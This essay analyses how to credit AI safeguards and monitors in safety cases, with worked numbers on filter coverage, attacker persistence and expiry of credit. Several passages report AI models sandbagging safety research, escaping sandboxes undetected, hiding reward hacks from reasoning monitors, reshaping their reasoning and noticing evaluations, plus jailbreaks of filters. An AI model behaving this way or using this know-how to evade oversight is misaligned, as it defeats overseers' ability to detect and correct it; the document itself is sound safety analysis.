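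A monitor can run all the time, have access to everything and still detect little. Suppose a model sometimes deliberately does poor work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completes 16% of the graded items when the developer describes the work as capabilities research, but only 10% when the developer describes it as safety research. The developer's monitor correctly flags 50 of 1,000 safety runs.

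The monitor's alerts alone would make the problem look rare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges more generally that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Comparing matched tasks reveals the shortfall but cannot identify the affected runs, so the number of demands is uncertain.

The drop in the average from 16% to 10% means that at least 37.5% of runs were affected. That is the share if the model does nothing in the affected runs and works normally in the rest. If it does some work in the affected runs, the share must be higher, and could be 100%. The monitor has therefore detected between 5% and 13% of the affected runs, which gives a risk reduction factor of at most 1.15, even with perfect availability and coverage.

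## How does a derated safeguard enter an AI safety case?

A derated safeguard supports one intermediate claim in a safety case, which is that the safeguards keep a particular risk below a particular limit. The table shows a hypothetical case for a chatbot that receives 1,000 harmful attempts a year, meaning requests from people who intend to use the answer to do serious harm.

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence |
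|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The chatbot causes at most one serious incident in ten years | All the claims below |
| Limit | This allows at most 100 answered attempts a year | Experts' estimate that one answered attempt in 1,000 leads to an incident |
| Safeguards | The filter keeps answered attempts within the limit | The product of the three factors below |
| Availability | The filter runs 99% of the time | 990 of 1,000 test requests sent at random times found it running |
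| Coverage | 90% of harmful attempts pass through it | 180 of 200 attempts that investigators traced came through filtered channels |
| Effectiveness | It stops 95% of the attempts it examines | It stopped 190 of 200 test attacks |

The experts' estimate affects the limit as much as any measured factor. If one answered attempt in 100 leads to an incident, the limit falls from 100 to 10, and testing the filter would not reveal the error in the estimate.

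*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has a similar structure. Its top claim is that an AI assistant adds no more than a threshold amount, T, of a certain kind of risk. Three claims support it: the assistant can add that risk only by helping novices along one known route to harm, the safeguards keep the risk from that route below T, and the safeguards will stay in place.

Availability belongs under the last of these claims. The paper supports that claim with the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. Neither would reveal an ordinary outage. A derating record replaces this yes-or-no claim with availability measured as a fraction.

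### The invented case in full

Harmful attempts get past the filter in three ways. Ten of the 1,000 arrive while it is down. Of the other 990, 99 come through channels it does not cover. It examines the remaining 891 and misses 5% of them, or about 45. In total 154 get through, which exceeds the safety case's limit of 100 and gives a risk reduction factor of 6.5. A developer who relied only on the "95% effective" figure would have expected 50 to get through and concluded that the case met its limit.

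Suppose the developer adds a second check that stops half of whatever gets past the filter. If it examines all traffic and fails independently of the filter, 77 attempts remain and the case passes. But if it runs on the same servers and examines only the same traffic as the filter, it can't stop any of the 109 attempts that the filter did not examine. It can stop only half of the 45 that the filter examined but missed, which leaves 131. The true number could be higher if both checks tend to miss the same requests, as in the earlier joint-failure calculation.

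These figures are calculated as if the test results were exact. The 95% lower confidence bounds are 98.3% for availability, 85.8% for coverage and 91.7% for effectiveness. If the second check stopped 50 of 100 requests in its own test, the lower bound on the share it stops is 41.4%.

| Arrangement | Attempts that get through | With lower bounds for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness alone, ignoring availability and coverage | 50 | 83 |
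| Filter, derated | 154 | 227 |
| Filter and independent second check | 77 | 133 |
| Filter and second check on the same traffic | 131 | 198 |
| Filter extended to all traffic | 60 | 99 |

Using all the lower bounds together is pessimistic, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their worst at once. Each record contains at least ten failures, so under the earlier rule the risk calculation uses the central figures. The lower-bound column shows how much could change with more data. The independent second check passes with the central figures but fails with the lower bounds, so a careful reviewer would ask for more tests before relying on it.

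The last row is the best option because extending the filter to every channel meets the limit in both columns, provided the filter works as well on the new channels as on the old ones. Gaps in coverage account for 99 of the 154 attempts that get through, more than twice as many as the filter's own errors. A developer who looked only at the test score would probably have spent the money on a better classifier, but even a perfect one would let through 109 attempts.

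### Credit measured in effort

The invented case treats each attempt as a separate event that the filter either stops or misses, but real attackers try again after a failure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* therefore measures how much time the safeguards add to an attack, and calculates how many attackers would give up.

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the AI to answer them, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get one answer, two answers, and so on. The developer pays the testers for success and picks people who are more skilled than the novices they stand in for. The testers own no shares in the company, since shareholders would gain from a quick release. They may look up known attacks online or buy them, as a real attacker could.

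Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. The testers keep their accounts, but each offence that would have led to a ban adds time to their score. A second team determines how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

The next step shifts a curve. Let p(t) be a novice's chance of success after t days with an unprotected assistant, and let E be the extra days needed to evade the safeguards along the way. With the safeguards in place, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after t + E days:

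p_protected(t + E) = p_unprotected(t)

The developer combines this curve with an estimate of how long novices persist, the number of attempts a year and the damage per success. The result is an annual risk. Subtracting the risk that would exist without any assistant gives the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without an assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant by mistake. Anyone who copies it will find that no protected assistant ever adds risk.)

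In a simplified example with invented numbers, twenty novices attempt an attack each year, and a tenth of those who persist long enough succeed.

| | Days needed | Novices who persist that long | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Protected assistant | 90 | 10% | 0.2 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.9 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.1, so the safeguards cut the added risk by a factor of nine. But if 20% of novices would persist for 90 days, the protected assistant adds 0.3 successes, and the same safeguards cut the added risk only by a factor of three. Credit measured in effort therefore depends on how long attackers will persist, which is much harder to observe than a filter's uptime.

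An availability fraction has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for how attackers use an outage. A filter might be down for one hour in every 100. An attacker who notices this and can use all the answers at once needs only one outage, which comes within about four days, so the project takes 34 days instead of 30. But if each day's questions depend on the previous day's work, and only three answers a day are useful, as the experts in the paper's example assume, the attacker gets one day's worth of answers every 100 hours. The project then takes 125 days, longer than it would without the assistant. The outages remove nearly all the protection in the first case and almost none in the second, although availability is 99% in both.

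The two kinds of credit therefore suit different demands. A fraction works well for a leak in a plant, which is not a repeated attempt to get past the safeguard, and for careless or one-off misuse. For a determined attacker, the developer should convert outages and uncovered channels into time and calculate the total time for the shortest route through all of them. Red-team results will overstate E if the filter never went down during testing.

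The paper also allows for safeguards that fail suddenly. In the paper's example, the developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. The risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because novices need time to turn answers into harm. A month would be too slow for attacks that take only days, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

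It also calls its risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the paper, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several possible approaches. It is useful for derating mainly because it starts from what attackers need, then assesses how much each safeguard hinders them.

### How much exposure safeguards would have to remove

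A developer can also work backwards from a limit on harm to the credit the safeguards would need. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for cybercrime. Its reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 and which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten trials.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divided among ten types of attack. Each type has an assumed number of extra attacks that would follow if the public had access to the model, and an assumed success rate. For ransomware against large companies, for example, the assumptions are 5,000 extra attacks a year, of which 60% succeed at a cost of $4 million each, or $12 billion in total. Across all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year.

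The largest share of public exposure that would keep the harm within a benchmark is then a simple ratio:

allowed exposure = benchmark / added harm with public access

For a benchmark of $1 billion, the allowed exposure is 1/67.9, or about 1.5%. The safeguards would have to remove 98.5% of the exposure, which is a risk reduction factor of 68. For a benchmark of $500 million, the allowed exposure is 0.74% and the factor is 136. If harm falls in proportion to the attempts stopped, the filter in the invented case would leave 15.4% of the exposure, or $10.4 billion a year.

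Anterola and colleagues also compare ways of releasing the model.

| Release | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's internal use only | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

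The researchers assumed these percentages rather than measuring them. They describe the required 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, not as a level that vetting is known to achieve. An audit would have to measure how often impostors pass identity checks, jailbreaks work, and attackers take over legitimate accounts or steal the model.

Their formula for exposure resembles derating in reverse. It multiplies an attacker's chance of access, the capability that remains after safeguards, the rate of use and the chance of escaping detection, then adds a term for leakage, such as theft of the model. Because leakage is added, it sets a minimum for total exposure. If theft alone leaves 2% of the original exposure, stricter filters and identity checks cannot bring the total below 2%.

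The other inputs are also uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the cost of cybercrime runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the risk reduction factor required to meet the $1 billion benchmark ranges from 14 to 136. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes, where defenders can also use AI. If defenders cancelled out all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain and the required factor would be 18. The hypothetical filter's factor of 6.5 is too low in each of these cases. It would be enough only if cybercrime cost $100 billion and defenders also cancelled out all the added harm from common crimes, which would lower the required factor to 3.7.

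The benchmark is a loose fit because it comes from SB 53, a California law that counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the figure as an order of magnitude. Read that way, the calculation implies that safeguards around a model with these abilities probably need to stop well over 90% of misuse, which a filter with ordinary gaps in coverage will not do.

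### Doubt about the argument

The numbers so far have all been failure rates within the argument. The argument itself could also be wrong, for example because the investigators who traced harmful attempts overlooked a whole channel. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can have 95% confidence in the forecast. That 95% is based on the forecaster's record and reasoning, and is separate from any probability the forecast itself gives for the weather.

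In the invented case, the figure of at most 154 successful attempts in 1,000 is part of the claim. A reviewer's 95% confidence in the reasoning is a separate number, and multiplying the two would be meaningless. Combining them requires an assumption about how many attempts succeed if the reasoning is wrong. Under the worst assumption, that the filter stops nothing, the expected number of successful attempts is 0.95 × 154 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 196 in 1,000.

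Like the earlier doubt about unrealistic test requests, this doubt limits how much credit a safeguard can receive. If the doubt is 5%, no safeguard can have a risk reduction factor above 20. The limit has little effect on heavily derated safeguards, because their claimed risk reduction was already modest.

Quantifying the doubt is difficult. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. This required detection within one day, a revised safety case within five more and a shutdown within one more. The argument had seven elements, counting the evidence for each step and the assumptions that connect them.

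If the elements are independent and the claim needs all of them, the confidence in the claim is the product of their probabilities. With seven elements, each needs a probability of about 99.3% for the claim to reach 95%, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. The paper's illustrative confidences are lower, and their product is 20%. A more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from one, gives zero. A complete safety case has many more than seven elements.

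This arithmetic also tends to lower the calculated confidence when an author makes an argument more thorough. Splitting one vague claim into three precise ones makes the argument easier to check, but it adds two more numbers below 1. Barrett and colleagues conclude, as the method's inventors did, that such figures are better for comparing versions of an argument than for establishing an absolute level of confidence.

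Comparing doubts can help a developer decide which to resolve first. In one example, the first doubt is that attackers have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks, which undermines the promise of detection within a day. The second is that managers under commercial pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. The developer should start with the doubt about detection, because resolving it would raise confidence in the claim by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for the doubt about shutdown, and would take less effort.

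A safety case should report a derated safeguard's credit alongside the doubts about it. A reviewer needs to see "154 in 1,000 get through, if the traced attempts are typical" and the reasons for thinking that they are. Barrett and colleagues recommend stating risks negatively, because decision-makers accept more risk when they hear the favourable version. It is therefore safer to lead with "154 in 1,000 get through" than with "85% effective".

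### Margins and effectiveness in the EU Code

Developers who sell general-purpose models in the European Union have another reason to measure how well their safeguards work. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those that pose "systemic risk".

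Developers who sign the Code must describe and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, including tiers of risk, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. Before release, they identify each risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. If it is not, they add safeguards and assess the risk again from the start. A safeguard would receive credit in this second assessment, when the developer has to judge how far it has lowered the risk.

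The Code treats safeguard effectiveness as something that can change, and signatories recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" it. They must also review their whole safety framework if they have reasonable grounds to think that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Near misses can also trigger a review. The assessment should include the surrounding system as far as the developer can reasonably foresee it, including other software that uses the model, because this can affect how well the safeguards work, including what derating calls their coverage.

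The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* sets the size of safety margins "based on uncertainty levels" in the assessment, and evaluates the effectiveness of safeguards against the measured level of risk. METR, which evaluates AI models, based this sample policy for an imaginary developer mainly on the Code and does not offer it as its own recommendation.

In the invented case, the gap between 154 and 227 could serve as the margin for small samples. It would not cover new attack methods or a more capable model, which need separate allowances.

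### False precision

A credit figure can be mistaken for a measurement, and the risk is greater with a product of three such figures. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to be hard to apply to frontier AI because the models are so complex and unpredictable. Their example is formal methods, which are used to prove mathematically that software behaves correctly.

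Derating requires less than a proof would, because it uses only counts of what happened to a set of demands and needs no theory of how the model works. The calculation can be useful even when its inputs are rough. In the invented case, coverage accounts for the largest loss, with 99 of 154 attempts on the central figures and 140 of 227 on the lower bounds. The advice to extend the filter to more channels therefore holds for both sets of figures. It remains uncertain whether an independent second check would meet the limit, since the result could be 77 or 133. A safety case should list which of its conclusions change within the range of its inputs.

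The objection is much stronger when there are no counts. The calculation of required exposure is given to three figures, but it depends on assumed percentages and a tenfold range in the cost of cybercrime. Conservative assumptions are only a partial remedy, because *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that evaluations with too many of them will "cry wolf" and burden developers for no benefit. If a factor is a guess, the author should label it as one and show how large it would have to be for the case to fail.

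### Who sets the threshold

An accurate failure rate can show that a system is safe enough only if someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object that AI companies are making that decision themselves. They write mainly about military uses, but the objection applies generally. They follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. He held that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much to tolerate. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept.

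They also criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using safety cases to produce targets. A safety case should show that a system meets a target that others have derived from an analysis of risk. A similar criticism applies to the misuse safety case, because the developer converts its own risk levels into the threshold T.

Derating can separate estimating a safeguard's reliability from setting the acceptable limit. If a developer publishes the figure of 154 attempts in 1,000 with the raw counts, a regulator can compare it with whatever limit it chooses. The developer should also have to state its own limit before the tests. Otherwise, a developer that had a limit of 100 in mind and got a result of 131 may find reasons to raise the limit to 150.

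But this answers only part of the objection. The developer in the invented case also chose the experts who estimated that one answered attempt in 1,000 leads to an incident, and changing that estimate would move the limit as effectively as changing the top claim. Taking a number from legislation, as Anterola and colleagues do, leaves developers with one less choice, but it does not settle what is tolerable. California's legislators used $1 billion to define a catastrophe and did not say that this much extra harm each year was acceptable. The objection still applies to the present thresholds, and derating cannot remove it.

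Industrial standards show what an outside requirement could look like. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective systems. The lowest level requires a risk reduction factor of between 10 and 100, which the invented filter, at 6.5, would not meet. AI developers also define levels, but Feakins and colleagues point out that these specify which capabilities need safeguards. If each level also set a required failure probability, a derated figure could be checked against it.

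### Hazards that nobody listed

The figures in a safety case can be excellent even if its list of hazards is wrong. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety engineers identify hazards first and design around them, from the first plans until the system is retired. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to start with a finished model and rely on tests that found nothing unacceptable. They note that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because test planes did not crash. Without such work during development, a safety case can become the mere paperwork described earlier, which they call "paper safety".

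In a related criticism, Khlaaf and Myers West argue that red-teaming a model for harmful answers, without defining a setting and listing what could go wrong there, is a poor substitute for established methods of hazard analysis.

Derating imposes some of this discipline. To count demands, a developer must first specify what the safeguard must prevent, for whom and through which channels. Filling in the coverage row of the table requires listing those channels, and the developer may well find one that is unfiltered. But the calculation cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has listed. The misuse safety case depends entirely on the claim that novices on one route are the only serious danger, and the evidence for that claim is experts' assessment of capability tests.

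Suppose that, without a filter, a system's listed hazard would cause five incidents in 1,000 years and an unlisted hazard would cause two. The filter cuts the listed incidents to 0.77, a factor of 6.5, but doesn't affect the unlisted ones. Total incidents therefore fall from 7 to 2.77, a factor of only 2.5. Even a perfect filter would reduce the total by a factor of only 3.5.

Hazard analysis also changes the order in which a developer considers its options. Feakins and colleagues put removing a hazard before reducing its risk. For a chatbot, that could mean taking dangerous material out of the training data before adding a filter. A model that never learned how to make a weapon needs no uptime log for that hazard and has no uncovered channels. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* treats how well removing the data works as an open question, partly because the same knowledge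 often has legitimate uses. Where removal works, it reduces the harm an answered request can do, so its effect belongs in the limit on answered attempts, not in the filter's credit.

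## How long does a derating factor stay valid?

A derating factor is based on past demands, so a safety case that uses it assumes that future demands will resemble them. This assumption can fail because the system changes, someone chooses demands that the safeguard handles badly, or the evidence has grown old. A long record does not solve any of these problems. For example, ten thousand tests of last year's system give a precise figure for that system, but this year's system may perform differently.

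### Power stations that start more often

Electricity planners usually assume that a power plant will break down as often in future as it has in the past. Wind and solar power put this in doubt, because they force other plants to start and stop more often. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Considering Generator Cycling in Resource Adequacy* (2019) reports that, in US records from 1980 to 2017, coal plants with more starts per year had higher outage rates in almost every age group, although the effect was weaker in the newest plants.

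EPRI then estimated the effect on a grid with a peak demand of 6 to 7 GW. It picked 11 gas and coal units that were likely to start more often and added 1.5 percentage points to each one's outage rate, so the largest went from 4.0% to 5.5%. The peak demand that the grid could serve with the same reliability fell by 254 MW.

The extra outages remove only about 60 MW on average. The loss is probably so much larger because shortages tend to occur when several big units are out together. If two units have independent outages and each is out 4% of the time, both are out 0.16% of the time. If each is out 5.5% of the time, both are out 0.30% of the time, nearly twice as often. Similarly, a small drift in each of several safeguards can greatly change the protection they give together.

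In a second grid, with a peak above 70 GW, raising the outage rates of older gas plants by two percentage points led to a loss of 843 MW. EPRI assumed these increases rather than forecasting them, and in both grids the uncertainty about future demand was larger. EPRI expects past outage rates to hold fairly well for a season ahead but says they may shift over three years. Britain's main capacity auction buys capacity four years ahead.

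### When the monitored model changes

A monitor's derating factor depends on the model it watches as well as on the monitor itself. The monitor is often a second model that reads an AI agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a particular system. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they expected.

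One of these properties is that models have had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A monitor that reads reasoning cannot catch a plan that the model never writes down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

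The researchers also had models try to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The combined risk reduction factor for the sandbox and monitor therefore fell from at least 6.7 to 2.2. The newest model tested, which AISI did not identify, escaped without an alarm in 32% of attempts, so the factor has not fallen steadily.

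The 45% is a share of all escape attempts, and attempts that fail to get out don't count as misses, so it is not the monitor's own miss rate. If 60% of attempts had got out, for example, the monitor would have missed three quarters of the escapes. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Refusals reduce the number of demands, so they belong in the demand frequency, not the monitor's credit. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the released version may refuse more often.

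Training can also change a monitor's derating factor. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned its reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

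These are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. A monitor that reads only reasoning does not cover hacks that the reasoning never mentions, so even if it recognised every mention, it could catch at most 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end.

Hacking also seems to have become more common, since solution features associated with it rose by 26%. The table assumes that hacks rose by the same 26% from an invented starting level of 100.

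| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Highest possible risk reduction factor | 8.9 | 2.7 |

A perfect reader of the model's reasoning would miss four times as many hacks as before and catch slightly fewer. Hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, so anyone who judged the trend from the model's vocabulary would have been badly misled. These terms stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop.

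The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures show how far a derating factor can move but don't measure any change for Gemini 4 Argon. According to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors. A safety case that credits a reasoning monitor should list that commitment as an assumption and include a way to check it.

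Ordinary progress from one model to the next can be just as disruptive. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested whether models can reword or censor their reasoning on request. The 13 models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives later results for three OpenAI models, on reasoning of moderate length: 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. A safety case that relied on the first study to show that models could not shape their reasoning would have been out of date within the year.

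These tests measure what models can do when told to, not what they do unprompted. Astra also received about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This could mean that the monitor will face half as many demands, but part of the drop may come from weaker detection, because the checking process can flag only what it detects.

A change to the monitor's input can matter as much as a new model. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when shown only the actions and 51% when also shown the full reasoning, so its risk reduction factor fell from 5.3 to 2.0. OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation, and in other experiments reasoning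 helped monitors. Even so, the result suggests that extra input can lower a monitor's credit.

### When someone chooses the demand

A leak or a cold snap meets a safeguard in whatever condition it happens to be, which is why the earlier formula weights each condition by its share of demands. An attacker who knows where the safeguard is weakest can direct every attempt there. The share of that condition rises to 1, and the credit falls to the lowest fraction stopped in any condition the attacker can reach:

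D = min dᵢ

Most safeguards face a mixture of people who know the weak point and people who don't. If k is the share of demands that come from those who know it and can use it, then:

D = (1 − k) × weighted average + k × minimum

Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests in condition A, 80% in condition B and 40% in condition C. Uninformed users send 70% of their requests in A, 25% in B and 5% in C. The weighted average is 88.5% and the minimum is 40%.

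| Share of informed demands (k) | Fraction stopped | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 8.7 |
| 10% | 83.7% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 64.3% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 40% | 1.7 |

What to improve depends on which of the two rules applies. Raising the fraction stopped in condition A from 95% to 99% increases the factor for uninformed users from 8.7 to 11.5 but doesn't change the factor for informed attackers. Raising the fraction stopped in condition C from 40% to 80% increases the factor for uninformed users only to 10.5 but triples the factor for informed attackers, from 1.7 to 5.

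The estimated minimum can be too high, because an attacker may know of a worse condition than any the developer has tested. Chance tends to make it too low. If a filter truly stops 90% of requests in each of ten conditions, and the developer runs 20 tests in each, the lowest observed rate will be about 79% on average. The developer should therefore retest the conditions that scored worst, with fresh requests, before using their results.

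An obvious objection to the minimum rule is that it assumes attackers already know the weak points, when finding one takes effort. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, about 40 times as long. Every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Strictly applied, the minimum rule could therefore give both generations no credit, which would hide a real improvement.

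Attackers also risk detection while searching for a weak point. Suppose it takes 30 attempts to find condition C, and each attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed. About 21% of attackers will find C before their account is closed (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The developer can then justify a k well below 1, provided that closing an account stops the attacker.

This reply is persuasive for careless or casual misuse. It is weaker for a determined attacker, for whom several hours of work is a small part of a months-long project. It fails once somebody shares what they have found, because the next attacker doesn't need to search, and k can jump within a day even though the filter has not changed. A safety case should use the weighted average for accidental demands and the minimum for deliberate ones, unless the developer has evidence for a particular value of k, for example from investigations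 of past attempts.

The monitored AI may influence when demands on the monitor arise. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching. If a model misbehaves less, or more openly, when it suspects a test, the test measures the monitor under relatively easy conditions.

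A monitor may deserve more credit against harm that takes long, difficult work than against harm that takes one simple step. The monitor in AISI's sandbox tests caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat reasoning monitors when motivated to, but it performs worse on hard tasks when it does so.

### When the safety case ages

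Safety cases for AI models rarely specify how long they hold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers obtain a case's period of validity and the justification for it. The closest statement the reviewers found is in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model the case covers. If a model stays below Google's alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing will also stay below the capability level.

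The case argues that the model lacks the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm covertly. The reviewers' basic concern was that this awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer is actively building capabilities that would undermine the case. They therefore want each case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

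Google's later report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026 and quoted by thezvi, supports this. Google could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching its threshold for stealth and situational awareness. The inability argument may have been sound for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google could not simply reuse it for Argon. A safety case for Argon has to rely more on safeguards, and therefore on the credit given to them.

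A safety case can also become outdated while the model stays the same. The reviewers describe how a deployed model could weaken the developer's defences, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and leave gaps for a later model to exploit. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal this, so someone also has to check whether the people and procedures in the safety case still work as described.

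Forecasts are a poor guide to how long a safety case will last. In the May 2026 report introduced by *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI warned that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode. Seven months later, some of them had weakened faster than AISI's own researchers expected.

### Setting an expiry date

No established rule fixes how long credit for an AI safeguard should last, but a developer can derive a date from the margin in the case and the speed at which the safeguard might decline:

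period of validity = margin / fastest plausible decline − time needed to retest and respond

In the earlier hypothetical example, the filter lets through 60 of 1,000 harmful attempts when extended to all traffic, and the limit is 100. It therefore stops 94% of attempts and has to stop at least 90%. If repeated tests have shown declines of up to one percentage point a month, the four-point margin would last four months at that rate. If retesting and fixing the filter would take one month, the credit should expire after three months.

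The period also has to leave time for review. Six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's case. A three-month credit would expire just as such a review ended, so a developer that updates its models every three months needs either reviewers who follow the evidence as it arrives or a wider margin.

Regular tests between expiry dates must be large enough to detect a decline. With 300 test requests, a filter that still stops 94% will miss about 18, and one that has slipped to 90% will miss about 30. If the developer sets the alarm at 25 misses or more, it will detect the slip about 86% of the time and raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. With 30 requests, the expected misses are 1.8 and 3, which are too close to tell apart.

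If the date passes without a new measurement, the credit should drop to zero. This is harsh, because the filter did not suddenly stop working on that date. But under a gentler rule, a developer that suspected a decline could keep most of its credit by not testing.

### Events that reset a factor

An expiry date deals with gradual decline. To deal with sudden changes, the safety case must also list in advance the events that end the credit immediately.

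| Event | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| A new version of the monitored model, or training that affects what the monitor reads | Coverage, detection and demand frequency |
| A change to the safeguard's model, instructions, inputs or alarm threshold | Detection and timely response |
| A new channel, tool or group of users | Coverage, detection and demand frequency |
| Someone finds or publishes a way past the safeguard | The minimum, and the share of informed attackers |
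| Behaviour that the case named as invalidating | The whole argument |

A reset may invalidate only some of the evidence. If a developer retrains its filter but keeps the same servers and channels, the old detection results no longer apply, but the uptime log and the list of channels remain good evidence. This is a practical reason to record the factors separately.

Developers should not be able to use a reset to escape a bad record. The owner of a British interconnector can clear a bad record by refurbishing the cable, which costs money, but a developer could release a trivial update to its filter in an afternoon. After an update, the credit should therefore stay at or below its old level until new tests support a higher one. If the update might have made the filter worse, the developer should keep the old version in service until the new one passes its tests, or return to the strict controls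 it used at first.

### How much old evidence to carry over

Software has an advantage over power stations here, because a developer can run last year's tests on this year's version. Rerunning the old test requests is usually better than carrying over the old results. It also shows which requests the old version stopped and the new one misses, which might not be clear from comparing two overall scores. Some of the requests must be new each time, however, because a filter trained on the old ones will get an inflated score.

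Old results still have some value if new tests are expensive, as they are when skilled people have to carry them out. The developer can count them at a discount, as if the old record contained fewer tests. How few depends on how much the miss rate has tended to change from one version to the next. If the old miss rate is p, and the changes have a standard deviation of s, a beta prior with that spread is worth:

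equivalent tests = p(1 − p) / s² − 1

Suppose the old version missed 5% of requests, and past updates have typically moved the miss rate by two percentage points. The old record is worth about 120 tests of the new version (0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² − 1), even if it contains a million tests. If updates typically move the rate by five points, the record is worth only 18.

The choice can change the credit substantially. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 requests and the new one misses 10 of 100.

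| Old record counted as | Estimated miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tests | 5.5% | 18 |
| 120 tests | 7.3% | 14 |
| No tests | 10% | 10 |

Counting the old record in full would nearly hide that the new version missed requests at twice the rate. But ignoring the old record would discard evidence that filters of this design usually miss about 5% of requests, which means the new version's ten misses in 100 may be partly bad luck.

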